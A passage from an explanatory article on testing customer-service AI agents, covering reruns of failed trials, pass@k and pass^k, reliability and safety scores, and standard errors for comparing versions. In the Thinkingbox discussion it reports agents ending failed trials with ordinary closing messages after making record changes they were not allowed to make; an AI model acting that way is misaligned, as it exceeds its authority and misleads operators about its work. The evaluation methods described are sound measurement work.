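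Seven later DeepSeek trials failed for a different reason. The model used its entire 12,000-token allowance on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer. The shop should count such a trial as a failure, because a real customer would get no reply. *MANGO Arena* recommends reporting separately how often an agent never made a decision, which would make both kinds of problem visible.

Benchmarks differ on which trials count as failed and which as invalid. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on managing computer infrastructure, retries a trial if a fault occurs before the agent starts and scores it if the fault occurs later, so an agent can't get another attempt by breaking its own environment. *PAST-Bench* (2026) gives zero to every trial that crashes or times out and never reruns it. That rule is simple and hard to abuse, but it would count an outage at the provider as a failure by the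 shop's agent.

Timeouts need care because a trial may spend much of its time waiting. Inspect can set one limit on total time and another on working time, which excludes waits caused by rate limits. The shop could allow each trial five minutes of working time and 20 minutes in total. A trial that reaches the five-minute limit has timed out, and one that reaches the 20-minute limit while waiting for the provider is invalid. If only the judge crashed, the shop can grade the stored transcript again and keep the trial.

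### Which trials to run again

Suppose an engineer suspects that many failures were technical and reruns all of them. At its usual 75% pass rate, the agent passes 3,750 of the 5,000 trials and fails 1,250, all in the cases where it succeeds half the time. About 625 of the reruns pass, which raises the pass rate to 4,375/5,000, or 87.5%. Another round would raise it to about 94%. The rate rises even though the agent hasn't improved, because a trial now counts as a pass if any of its attempts succeeds, not just the first.

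A harness's rerun settings can introduce a less obvious version of this mistake. NVIDIA's harness treats a conversation with fewer than two agent replies as a possible model hang and counts it as a failure. An option reruns these conversations, but NVIDIA leaves it off by default because replacing a guaranteed failure with a fresh attempt "biases the success rate upward". The harness automatically reruns only conversations with no turns, which contain nothing to measure.

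The agent can also cause crashes. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that if a bug in the agent affects only certain inputs, automatic retries give the agent extra chances to succeed on those inputs. For example, the shop's agent might crash whenever a customer uses an emoji. The harness would rerun the trial until the simulated customer happened not to use one, so the bug wouldn't appear in the results.

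The shop should therefore rerun a trial only if the log shows a cause outside the agent, with the same precautions as for simulator errors. Two reruns per trial are a reasonable maximum. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, follows a similar rule. It chooses which runs to count by their status and completion time, never by their scores. Reruns can be common. Besides its 768 scored runs, it had 215 that ended in failed model calls and 108 that the infrastructure cancelled.

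Some trials may still have no valid result after two reruns. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, reports the pass rate both with and without errors in the denominator. If 50 of the shop's 5,000 trials remained invalid and 3,713 of the others passed, the true pass rate would lie between 74.3% and 75.3%, calculated the same way as the range for UNCERTAIN adherence results. That range is narrow enough to ignore. With 500 invalid trials it could span ten points, so the shop should set a maximum number of invalid trials beforehand and repeat the job if it exceeds that number. Inspect can enforce the limit by marking a run that exceeds it as an error.

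Published scores rarely come with a count of failed or skipped runs. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models, and none reported this count next to the score. Most dropped failed runs without showing how many.

### A schedule for tests

Running 5,000 trials after every edit to the instructions would be slow and expensive. The shop can run a small set after each change and save larger sets for overnight runs or releases. The costs below are the earlier estimates without caching, and the times assume 50 trials in parallel.

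| When | Cases × trials | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each change | 30 × 1 | 3 minutes | $6 |
| Every night | 200 × 5 | 1 hour | $211 |
| Before a release | 200 × 25 | 5 hours | $1,057 |

The nightly run costs the most over time, at about $77,000 a year, or $35,000 with caching. A company that changes its agent only twice a month could run it weekly. *Capabilities Overview*, from the data company K2view, describes a testing tool with both nightly and weekly schedules.

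Software can start the small set of tests automatically. Bhattiprolu's *How to enable Agentforce Testing Center in Gearset Pipeline* describes a service that runs the tests whenever a proposed change affects a Salesforce agent. PolyAI, which makes voice agents, suggests publishing each draft to a sandbox, running the relevant tests and promoting the draft only if they pass.

If a failed test blocks a change, the small set should contain only cases that the agent reliably passes. If the set included ten of the shop's unsteady cases, all ten would pass in only one of every 1,024 runs, and engineers would learn to ignore the result. The unsteady cases belong in the nightly run, where five trials of each can show whether they are getting better or worse.

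The nightly run is useful even when nobody has changed the agent. If the score drops by more than chance would explain, the shop can look for a change at the model provider, in the testing service or in its own sandbox before rewriting the agent's instructions.

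## What repeated trials show that one pass rate hides

The nightly run gives the shop five results for each of its 200 cases, or 1,000 in total. The overall pass rate is 75%, but that doesn't show whether the 250 failures come from a few kinds of request or could happen to any customer. The shop needs to know which before it decides what to fix.

### Pass rate, pass@k and pass^k

If a case passed c of its n trials, its pass rate is c/n. The average of these rates over the suite estimates how often a single attempt succeeds. For repeated attempts at the same case, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. When k = 1, both equal the pass rate.

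Sierra, which introduced pass^k with τ-bench, gives these estimates for one case:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n, and is zero when there are fewer than k to choose from. The suite's score is the average over its cases. Both estimates are unbiased, meaning they would be right on average if the shop repeated the whole test many times.

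Suppose Mara's case passes four of its five trials tonight. Of the ten possible sets of three trials, four contain only passes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.40. All ten contain at least one pass, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1.

Cubing the pass rate instead overestimates pass^3 on average. Here it would give 0.8^3, or 0.512. If the shop repeatedly ran five trials of a case that really succeeds half the time, the formula would average 0.125, which is the true pass^3. Cubing would average 0.20, because it raises the estimate more after a lucky run than it lowers it after an unlucky one. Over the shop's whole suite, cubing would give about 60%, while the true figure is 56%.

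The formulas also assume that earlier attempts leave the outside state unchanged for later ones, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that passing every trial, or none, doesn't prove that the true pass rate is exactly 100% or 0%. For example, a case that succeeds 97% of the time has an 86% chance of passing all five trials.

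Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that have to be dependable. A programmer can ask for ten versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests, but Mara has only one conversation. The shop could retry a failed refund only if the attempt had done no damage and the shop knew it had failed. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed trials from Microsoft's Thinkingbox tests. About 85% ended with an ordinary closing message, and in 43% the agent had made a change to the records that it shouldn't have made.

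A pass@k much higher than the pass rate still shows developers that the agent can find a solution but often doesn't. That may justify further training to make the successful behaviour more common, although *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* notes that pass@k neither predicts nor limits the result of that training. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, which had an average pass rate of 52% but solved 89% of cases at least once in 20 attempts, on a separate pool of 187 tasks. Its average pass rate rose to 61%.

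### Three agents with the same average

A pass rate of 75% is compatible with very different values of pass^3. The table compares the shop's agent with two other invented agents.

| Agent | Pass rate | pass^3 | pass^5 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 75% of the time in every case | 75% | 42% | 24% | 98% |
| The shop's agent: half the cases always, the other half 50% of the time | 75% | 56% | 52% | 94% |
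| Three quarters of the cases always, the rest never | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and so passes three trials in a row 42% of the time. That calculation fits only the first row. Anthropic also says that pass^k falls to 0% by ten trials, but the shop's agent would still have a pass^10 of about 50%, because half its cases always pass.

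The shop can tell the agents apart by counting how many cases passed zero, one, two, three, four or five times. These are the counts it should expect on a typical night.

| Agent | 0 of 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% in every case | 0 | 3 | 18 | 53 | 79 | 47 |
| The shop's agent | 3 | 16 | 31 | 31 | 16 | 103 |
| Always or never | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 |

Five trials are enough to show the overall pattern but not to classify every case. About three of the shop's unsteady cases will pass all five by luck, so it should expect 103 perfect scores instead of 100.

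The agent that either always or never passes a given case is the easiest to repair. An engineer can read one or two transcripts from each of the 50 failing cases and look for a missing instruction, a tool that can't do the job, or a mistake in the test case. A successful repair is also easy to recognise, because a case that never passed now passes. Until then, the shop can send requests of those kinds to a person.

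If every case fails a quarter of the time, the cause is more likely to be something that all the conversations share, such as an identity check that the agent sometimes skips. The shop should look for the step where failed conversations most often go wrong, then enforce that step in software, simplify the instructions or try another model. Handing the hard requests to a person wouldn't help, since no request is harder than the others.

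The shop's own agent has 100 unsteady cases, and most of them have both passing and failing transcripts of the same request. An engineer can compare a passing transcript with a failing one to find where the agent's decisions first differ. If the agent sometimes counts the 30-day refund window from the order date and sometimes from the delivery date, one clearer sentence in the policy might fix several cases.

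Readers can't see any of this when a team publishes only an average. Bjarnason and colleagues observe that many papers do this, too often from a single run, and rarely say how many runs they used.

### Eight attempts and eight customers

pass^k repeats the same case k times, so it differs from the chance that k different customers all get good service. If customers arrive at random, in the same mix as the suite, and their conversations are independent, that chance is the pass rate raised to the power k. For eight customers, it is 0.75⁸, or about 10%, for all three agents in the tables, while the shop's pass^8 is about 50%. pass^k is never lower than the chance for k random customers, and the two are equal only if every case has the same success rate.

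*AgentWorld* (2026) confuses the two. In its example, an agent passed eight of ten trials of a task. The formula gives a pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. At best, that would apply to eight users who all made the same request, and even then the estimate is extremely rough. Nine passes would have given 20%, and seven 0%. If the agent's true success rate were 80%, the chance of eight successes in a row would be about 17%. An estimate with k close to n becomes useful only after averaging over many cases.

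Pass^k measures whether customers with the same problem get the same correct answer. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund request in three attempts out of five and denies it in the other two. If each attempt were a different passenger, two of the five would be denied a refund they were as entitled to as the other three.

### From τ-bench to Thinkingbox

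Sierra published the first pass^k results in 2024. GPT-4o, the best model it tested, had an average pass rate of 61.2% on τ-bench's retail cases and 35.2% on the airline cases. Its pass^8 on the retail cases was below 25%.

If GPT-4o had succeeded 61.2% of the time in every retail case, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. If it had always passed some cases and always failed the others, its pass^8 would have stayed at 61%. The actual result, near 25%, suggests that the model handled some requests almost every time and was inconsistent on many more. The models are now old and some of the cases had faulty answers, so the figures are of historical interest, but they showed that an average of 61% was a poor measure of dependability.

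In 2026, Thinkingbox (Li et al.) tested 18 newer models 20 times on each of its 507 cases, or 10,140 trials per model. Every trial started from the same records in an isolated session. After each trial, code compared the database with the expected final state, and in 30 cases an LLM judge also checked the agent's last reply. A trial passed only if it passed every check. The table shows the seven models with the highest average pass rates.

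| Model | Pass rate | pass^20 | pass@20 | Cases with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 91.1% | 334 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 16.2% | 86.8% | 358 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 20.1% | 88.6% | 347 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 71.0% | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 93.9% | 408 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 7.5% | 89.4% | 415 |

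GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average pass rate, but Astra is much more consistent. Astra passed 231 cases all 20 times and never passed 147, so its result was always the same in about three quarters of the cases, compared with about a fifth for Kimi. Kimi passed nearly every case at least once but only 68 every time.

Most of the 147 cases that Astra failed in every trial were solvable. Kimi failed only 31 cases in every trial, so it must have solved at least 116 of Astra's 147 at least once. Astra would be the better choice for unattended refunds if the shop could keep the requests Astra always fails away from it. Kimi might suit a job in which a person checks several drafts and picks one.

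The pass^20 column gives the share of cases that passed all 20 trials, which is the unbiased estimate when k equals n. Li and colleagues report the shortcut, (c/n)²⁰, because the unbiased estimate is zero for any case with fewer than 20 passes, so it can't distinguish between weak models. The shortcut gives a case with 19 passes a score of 0.36. It raises GPT-5.4 from 25.2% to 30.6% and Kimi from 13.4% to 17.6%. The published figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.53%, equals its share of cases that passed all 20 trials, so the published column appears to mix the two methods.

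Some failures may also have nothing to do with the agent. Li and colleagues count technical errors, such as a failed call to the model, as unsuccessful trials. If 1% of trials had a technical error, the average pass rate would barely change, but a case that the agent always handles correctly would have only an 82% chance of passing all 20 trials.

Averages also hide differences between kinds of request. Claude Opus 5 has the highest overall pass rate, but it passed 50% of trials on travel bookings, while GPT-5.4 passed 68%. A hotel chain choosing between the two by overall score would pick the one that is worse at bookings.

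The ranking can change with far fewer than 20 trials. On the leaderboard of CAR-bench, another agent benchmark, GPT-5.2 leads the "Pass@1" column with 68%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 67%. On pass^3, Opus 4.6 leads 58% to 53%. The page describes Pass^1 as solving a case in at least one trial. With three trials, other benchmarks would call that pass@3. Anyone comparing scores from different leaderboards should check the definitions first.

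### Four dimensions of reliability

An agent can pass the same test every time and still fail when a customer words the request differently. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat repeatability as only one part of reliability. They define 12 measures in four dimensions, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | What it covers | Main formula |
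|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, similar steps and similar costs | For results: the average of (2p − 1)², where p is a case's pass rate |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with rewording, tool faults and changed data formats | Accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success | 1 − the average of (confidence − result)² |
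| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score) |

Outcome consistency is 1 for a case that always passes or always fails and 0 for one that passes half the time. The three agents with a 75% pass rate would score 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Overall consistency also includes how similar the agent's actions were across runs, in type and order, and how much the time and money it used varied.

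To measure predictability, the researchers asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100. An agent that is 90% confident and fails loses 0.9², or 0.81, on that task. Separate measures show whether confidence matches the success rate on average (calibration) and whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination). An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

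Overall reliability is the average of the first three dimensions. Safety stays separate because an average could conceal a rare but catastrophic failure.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues tested them on 26 τ-bench airline cases without known defects and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that must browse the web, read files and combine information. They ran each task five times unchanged. They also tried five rewordings, injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as field names and date formats.

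The main finding is that reliability improved less than accuracy over those two years. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. Most models handled tool faults and changed formats well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA.

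The size of the gap between accuracy and reliability partly reflects how the scores are calculated. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, which covers the τ-bench cases, gives that 2024 model an accuracy of 20.5% and an overall reliability of 0.70. The *GPT-5.2* page lists 60.3% and 0.81, and the *GPT-5.5* page lists 79.5% and 0.89. Haiku's reliability is so high partly because its robustness is 0.98. Robustness is a ratio, and an agent that seldom succeeds has little accuracy to lose. Starting from 0.70, reliability can't rise as steeply as accuracy.

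This doesn't undermine the results for individual measures, such as sensitivity to rewording. But the claim that reliability improved less than accuracy compares two scales with different starting points, and the researchers call their choice of measures and weights subjective. They also used only one agent design per benchmark. They set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

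### Compliance and harm

The compliance score is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule on a fixed list. For τ-bench, the rules prohibited unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and giving in to customers who tried to get around the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Skipping the identity check is a violation even if the caller turns out to be the account holder, so Mara's correct but unverified refund would count as one.

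The harm score covers only the tasks with a violation. The worst violation in each gets a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium or 1 for high, and the score is 1 minus the average weight. GPT-5.5 had a compliance score of 0.936 and a harm score of 0.400, so its safety score was

1 − (1 − 0.936) × (1 − 0.400) = 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 ≈ 0.962

Claude 3 Haiku's harm score was not much lower, at 0.300, but its compliance score was only 0.359, so its safety score was 0.551. The 0.962 for GPT-5.5 is only partly reassuring, because its violations, though rare, had an average weight of 0.6, which is worse than medium.

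The harm score can also fall when an agent improves, so it and the compliance score make sense only when read together. Suppose 50 of the shop's 1,000 trials contain a violation, 40 of low severity and ten of high severity. Compliance is 0.95, the harm score is 0.6 and the safety score is 0.98. If the shop then eliminates all 40 low-severity violations, compliance and safety both rise to 0.99, but the harm score drops to 0 because every remaining violation is of high severity.

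GPT-4o, a language model, identified violations and rated their severity, which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge is a weakness. LLM judges have done poorly at assessing whether an agent complied with a policy over a whole conversation, so small differences in these scores mean little without human labels.

### Credit for failing every time

A simpler problem with outcome consistency is that, on average, it comes out too high when there are only a few trials. A case that succeeds half the time should score 0, but five trials can't split evenly, so it never does. It scores 0.04 with two or three passes, 0.36 with one or four, and 1 with none or five. Over many sets of five trials, the average is 0.2. For the shop's suite, the expected score is 0.6, although the true value is 0.5.

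The shop can correct this by replacing S, the score from n trials per case, with (nS − 1)/(n − 1), which is right on average. With n = 5 and S = 0.6, the corrected score is (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5. Without the correction, an agent tested three times will tend to look more consistent than the same agent tested ten times.

A case that fails five times out of five gets full marks for consistency, which is debatable. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measure this way to separate reliability from capability. They argue that an agent with a fixed set of failures is easier to debug and can be deployed with guardrails, unlike one that fails on different tasks each time. They accept that a perfect agent would also be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from perfect, and two with the same accuracy, such as GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, can differ greatly in consistency.

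Outcome consistency can mislead when the agents being compared differ in accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.761 and GPT-5.5 scores 0.829, so they look similar. The published figures fit three runs of each of the 26 airline cases. If so, Haiku had the same result all three times in 19 cases and GPT-5.5 in 21. But Haiku would have passed at most three of its 19, for a pass^3 of no more than 12%, while GPT-5.5 would have passed at least 18 of its 21, for a pass^3 of at least 69%. Rabanser and colleagues also report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary because they can solve a task in several ways. Some of the smaller models' consistency may come from failing the same cases every time.

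Whether a consistent failure is manageable also depends on what the agent does wrong. An agent that always hands gift refunds to a colleague is a small nuisance, while one that always pays strangers is just as consistent but does more harm. Both score zero on pass^k in those cases, so the shop should use pass^k to judge how well the agent serves customers and keep outcome consistency for comparing agents with similar pass rates.

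To protect customers from predictable failures, the shop has to recognise risky requests before the agent acts on them. The agent's own confidence ratings aren't much help. In random pairs of one success and one failure, the success had the higher rating 72% of the time for GPT-5.5, 57% for GPT-5.2 and 41% for Claude 3 Haiku, where guessing would give 50%. The agents also gave these ratings after the task, when a wrong refund would already have gone out.

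The kind of request is a better guide if the failures all involve the same kind. If the always-or-never agent's 50 failing cases were all gift refunds, the shop could start sending gift refunds to a person today. If the cases shared nothing that software could detect in advance, engineers would still know which transcripts to read, but the agent would keep turning away customers with those requests, or paying them the wrong amount, until somebody fixed it.

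## How certain a pass rate is, and whether a change is real

If the shop reran its 200 cases, or replaced them with 200 others, its pass rate would probably be a little above or below 75%. Anyone comparing that rate with last month's needs to know how much it can vary by chance. Much of the current practice for estimating this variation comes from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which applies the statistics used in ordinary experiments to tests of language models.

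### These 200 cases or others like them

A pass rate can describe how well the agent handles exactly these 200 cases, or how well it would handle new cases of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty comes from chance variation between trials, and the shop could remove nearly all of it by running every case enough times. An estimate of generalized accuracy also depends on which cases the shop happened to write, so its margin of error is wider. NIST's *New Report* points out that two models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions without differing significantly in general.

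Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, thinks benchmark accuracy is enough only when the questions themselves matter, as in a driving theory test with published questions. Wang calls Terminal-Bench's confidence intervals incorrect because they reflect only the variation between runs. But benchmark accuracy also suits the shop's nightly check for whether something has broken, because that check compares results on the same 200 cases. The shop needs generalized accuracy to predict how the agent will do on requests it hasn't tested.

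The calculation for new cases assumes that the shop drew its 200 cases at random from an unlimited pool, but test suites aren't normally built that way. The shop took its cases from old failures, support logs and a coverage table, so strictly the result describes other suites it might have built the same way. It is weak evidence of how the agent will perform with future customers unless the suite mirrors real traffic.

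### Where the uncertainty comes from

Suppose case i has a true pass rate pᵢ, which the shop would find if it could run the case forever. One trial gives a 1 or a 0, and the variance of that result is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Averaging K independent trials divides this variance by K. If the case is also a random pick from many possible cases, pᵢ itself varies, and that variance is added on top. Averaging over n independent cases then divides everything by n:

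variance of the pass rate = (B + W/K) / n

B is the variance between cases, the average squared distance of pᵢ from the overall pass rate. W is the run-to-run variance, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), averaged over the cases. B drops out for benchmark accuracy because the cases are fixed. The square root of the result is the standard error, and in about 95% of tests the measured pass rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one.

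Half the shop's cases always pass and half pass 50% of the time, so every case is 25 points from the average of 75%, and B is 0.25², or 0.0625. The steady cases have no run-to-run variance and the others have 0.25, so W is 0.125. With 200 cases and five trials,

standard error for new cases = √((0.0625 + 0.125/5) / 200) ≈ 2.1 points

standard error for this suite = √((0.125/5) / 200) ≈ 1.1 points

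The 95% interval therefore runs from about 71% to 79% for new cases and from about 73% to 77% for these 200.

The shop doesn't know the true rates, but it can estimate both standard errors from its results. For new cases, it divides the standard deviation of the 200 case averages by √200. For the fixed suite, it estimates W by averaging c(5 − c)/20 over the cases, where c is the number of passes out of five. Estimating run-to-run variation from only the five overall scores is much less precise. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of that estimate was about 500 times that of the estimate based on each question's results.

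A common mistake is to treat the 1,000 trials as independent, which gives a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000), or 1.4 points. That is too small for the pass rate on new cases, because five trials of Mara's refund all test the same request. It is too large for the pass rate on the fixed suite.

The formula also works for partial credit if you replace pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) with the variance of the scores. Scores on a single case can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense reimbursement task and 0.10 on another. Its best score equalled Claude Opus's best, so comparing only their best runs would have shown no difference between the two models.

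### More cases or more trials

The table applies the same formula to other designs for the shop's test.

| Cases × trials | Total trials | Standard error, this suite | Standard error, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 1 | 200 | 2.5 points | 3.1 points |
| 200 × 5 | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 200 × 25 | 5,000 | 0.5 points | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 1.4 points |

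Running 1,000 different cases once each estimates the pass rate on new cases more precisely than running 200 cases 25 times each, with a fifth as many runs. Even an unlimited number of trials wouldn't bring the standard error for 200 cases below 1.8 points, because more trials don't reduce B. The 25 trials the shop runs before a release make sense for checking this suite and comparing versions, but they barely improve the forecast for new cases. But if the shop ran 1,000 cases only once each, it couldn't separate B from W, so it couldn't work out the standard error for the fixed suite or see which cases are unsteady.

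In Miller's example, question difficulty is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which makes W twice B, as it also is for the shop. Two trials per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but however many trials are run, the cut never exceeds two thirds.

Whether extra trials or extra questions help more depends on the suite. NIST describes two sets of questions, one about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. A group of models averaged about 83% on each. The models answered any single table question more consistently than a logic question, but their success varied more from one table question to the next. Extra trials would therefore narrow the interval more for the logic set, and extra questions would narrow it more for the table set. Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question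 along with the ability of each model. These can narrow the interval further, but they require more assumptions about the data.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce W. Suppose the shop's 100 unsteady cases became predictable at temperature zero, with half always passing and half always failing. The average would still be 75% and W would be zero, but B would triple to 0.1875. The standard error for new cases would rise from 2.1 to 3.1 points, and running more trials of each case would not lower it.

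### VitaBench's 32 trials

VitaBench tested how many runs are enough. It did 32 independent runs, repeatedly drew k of them at random, for each k from 1 to 20, and compared their average with the average of all 32. The mean squared error was 77.5% lower with four runs than with one. VitaBench used four for its main results because it judged that eight added too little to justify doubling the number of runs.

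The 77.5% follows almost entirely from arithmetic. Averaging four independent runs cuts the squared error by 75% for any agent. Measuring the error against an average that includes the same four runs lowers it a little more:

1 − (1/4 − 1/32) / (1 − 1/32) ≈ 77.4%

By the same formula, eight runs would cut the error by about 90%, leaving less than half the error that remains after four. Whether that is worth the money depends on how small a difference the tester needs to detect. The analysis covers only run-to-run variation on a fixed set of cases, so it can't show whether VitaBench has enough cases.

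### Two hundred paraphrases of 20 scenarios

Every standard error so far assumes that the cases are independent, so that knowing how the agent does on one says nothing about another. Suppose instead that the shop wrote 20 scenarios and had a language model paraphrase each of them ten times. If all ten versions of a scenario have the same true pass rate, the suite contains only 20 independent draws from the supply of possible scenarios. The differences between cases now shrink with 20 instead of 200:

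√(0.0625/20 + 0.125/1,000) ≈ 5.7 points

The 95% interval for new scenarios runs from about 64% to 86%, more than twice as wide as before, even though the report still lists 200 cases and 1,000 trials. The standard error for these exact 200 cases is still 1.1 points, because that estimate doesn't involve sampling new scenarios.

Real paraphrases fall somewhere between identical and independent, because agents can be sensitive to wording. Miller handles this with a clustered standard error:

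clustered SE² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s is a case's score, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different cases in the same group. If cases in a group tend to score above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. When all the groups are the same size, the shop can get nearly the same answer by averaging each scenario's results and treating the 20 averages as its data.

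The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 without the correction. On another reading test, the correction increased the standard error by only 10%. The shop should look for groups even if it never asked for paraphrases, because ten cases that test the same refund deadline, or that a model generated from one row of the coverage table, may well pass or fail together.

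### Pass rates near 100%

The usual interval, the pass rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when all or nearly all cases pass. If all 30 cases in the shop's small set pass in a single run, the estimated variance is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If 29 pass, it runs from 90% to 103%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated results whose true pass rate they knew. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the results, were also too narrow. They recommend the Wilson interval, which for a measured rate p is

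(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95%. For 30 passes out of 30 it runs from 88.6% to 100%, and for 29 out of 30 from 83.3% to 99.4%. A simple Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that every pass rate is equally likely, gives almost the same answer and is just as easy to compute. Miller's simpler formula is meant for tests with many questions, and at 75% on 200 cases the choice hardly matters.

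The Wilson formula assumes independent results, so the shop can't apply it to all 1,000 trials, which come from running 200 cases five times each. It can instead use one trial from each case, or count the cases that passed all five times. For groups of related cases, Bowyer and colleagues found that even the clustered standard error gave intervals too narrow in small samples, and that a Bayesian model of the groups did better.

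If an agent never breaks a rule in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is roughly 3/n. This comes from setting (1 − f)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no failures when the true failure rate is f, to 5%. With 300 trials, the limit is about 1%, since an agent that failed 1% of the time would still have a 4.9% chance of passing them all. If 1,000 people a year try to get somebody else's refund, about ten could succeed even though the agent passed all 300 tests. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 trials with no failures.

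Each of those trials has to use a different case. Running Mara's case 300 times without a failure sets a limit of 1% for Mara's case only. If all 1,000 trials of the shop's 200 cases passed, the limit for new cases would be about 1.5% (3/200), not 0.3% (3/1,000), because the agent could fail every time on a kind of request that none of the 200 cases includes. The limit also assumes that the grader would have noticed a failure.

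### Comparing versions 42 and 43

Suppose version 43 scores 80% on the same suite where version 42 scored 75%. The standard errors for new cases are 2.1 points for version 42 and 2.0 for version 43. If the two results were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √(2.1² + 2.0²), or 2.9 points. The interval for the improvement would then run from −0.7 to 10.7 points, so version 43 might be no better.

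But both versions were tested on the same cases. An easy case is usually easy for both, and subtracting the pass rates case by case removes the effect of that shared difficulty. If Mara's case passed three of five trials with version 42 and all five with version 43, the difference in its pass rate is +0.4. Individual trials don't need to be matched, because the third trial of one version is unrelated to the third trial of the other.

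In this invented example, version 43 always passes 20 of the cases that version 42 passed half the time, and the rest are unchanged. The 200 differences would then average 0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.26. The paired test is

standard error = 0.26 / √200 ≈ 1.8 points

z = 5 / 1.84 ≈ 2.7

If the versions were equally good on average, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur less than 1% of the time. The 95% interval for the improvement is 1.4 to 8.6 points. The shop gets this extra precision without running more trials, so it should keep the results for every case as well as the two overall scores.

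With only one trial per case, the test uses only the cases whose verdict changed between versions, because cases that passed with both or failed with both give no evidence about which version is better. In the example, the shop should expect about 50 changed verdicts, 30 for the better and 20 for the worse. If the versions were equally good, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 30–20 would occur about 20% of the time. The shop therefore can't distinguish the same five-point improvement from luck with a single run.

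This is the exact form of McNemar's test, a method from 1947. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that looks only for declines to check whether making a model cheaper to run has made it worse. Rerunning the same model on 25,282 questions changed 1.3% of the verdicts, and using different hardware or serving software changed 2.4% to 2.8%. One compressed model changed 8.7% of the verdicts without losing accuracy, while another changed 9.0% and lost 0.79 points, far more than chance would explain. The two compressed models changed nearly the same number of verdicts, so the difference in accuracy came mostly from how many changed from right to wrong rather than from wrong to right.

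Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping questions that are unlikely to change. On one large test, 5,604 of 12,032 questions gave the same result in ten slightly randomised runs. Leaving them out missed only 356 of the 2,472 results that changed in a later comparison. The shop shouldn't drop its steady cases, though. Compression tends to change results that were already close, but a careless edit to the refund instructions can break a case that has passed every night for a year.

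### How large a change the shop can detect

Before running a comparison, the shop can calculate how many cases it needs. Miller's formula for a paired test is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D + W₁/K + W₂/K) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest change worth detecting, D is the variance across cases of the true difference between the versions, and W₁ and W₂ are the two versions' run-to-run variances. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size δ.

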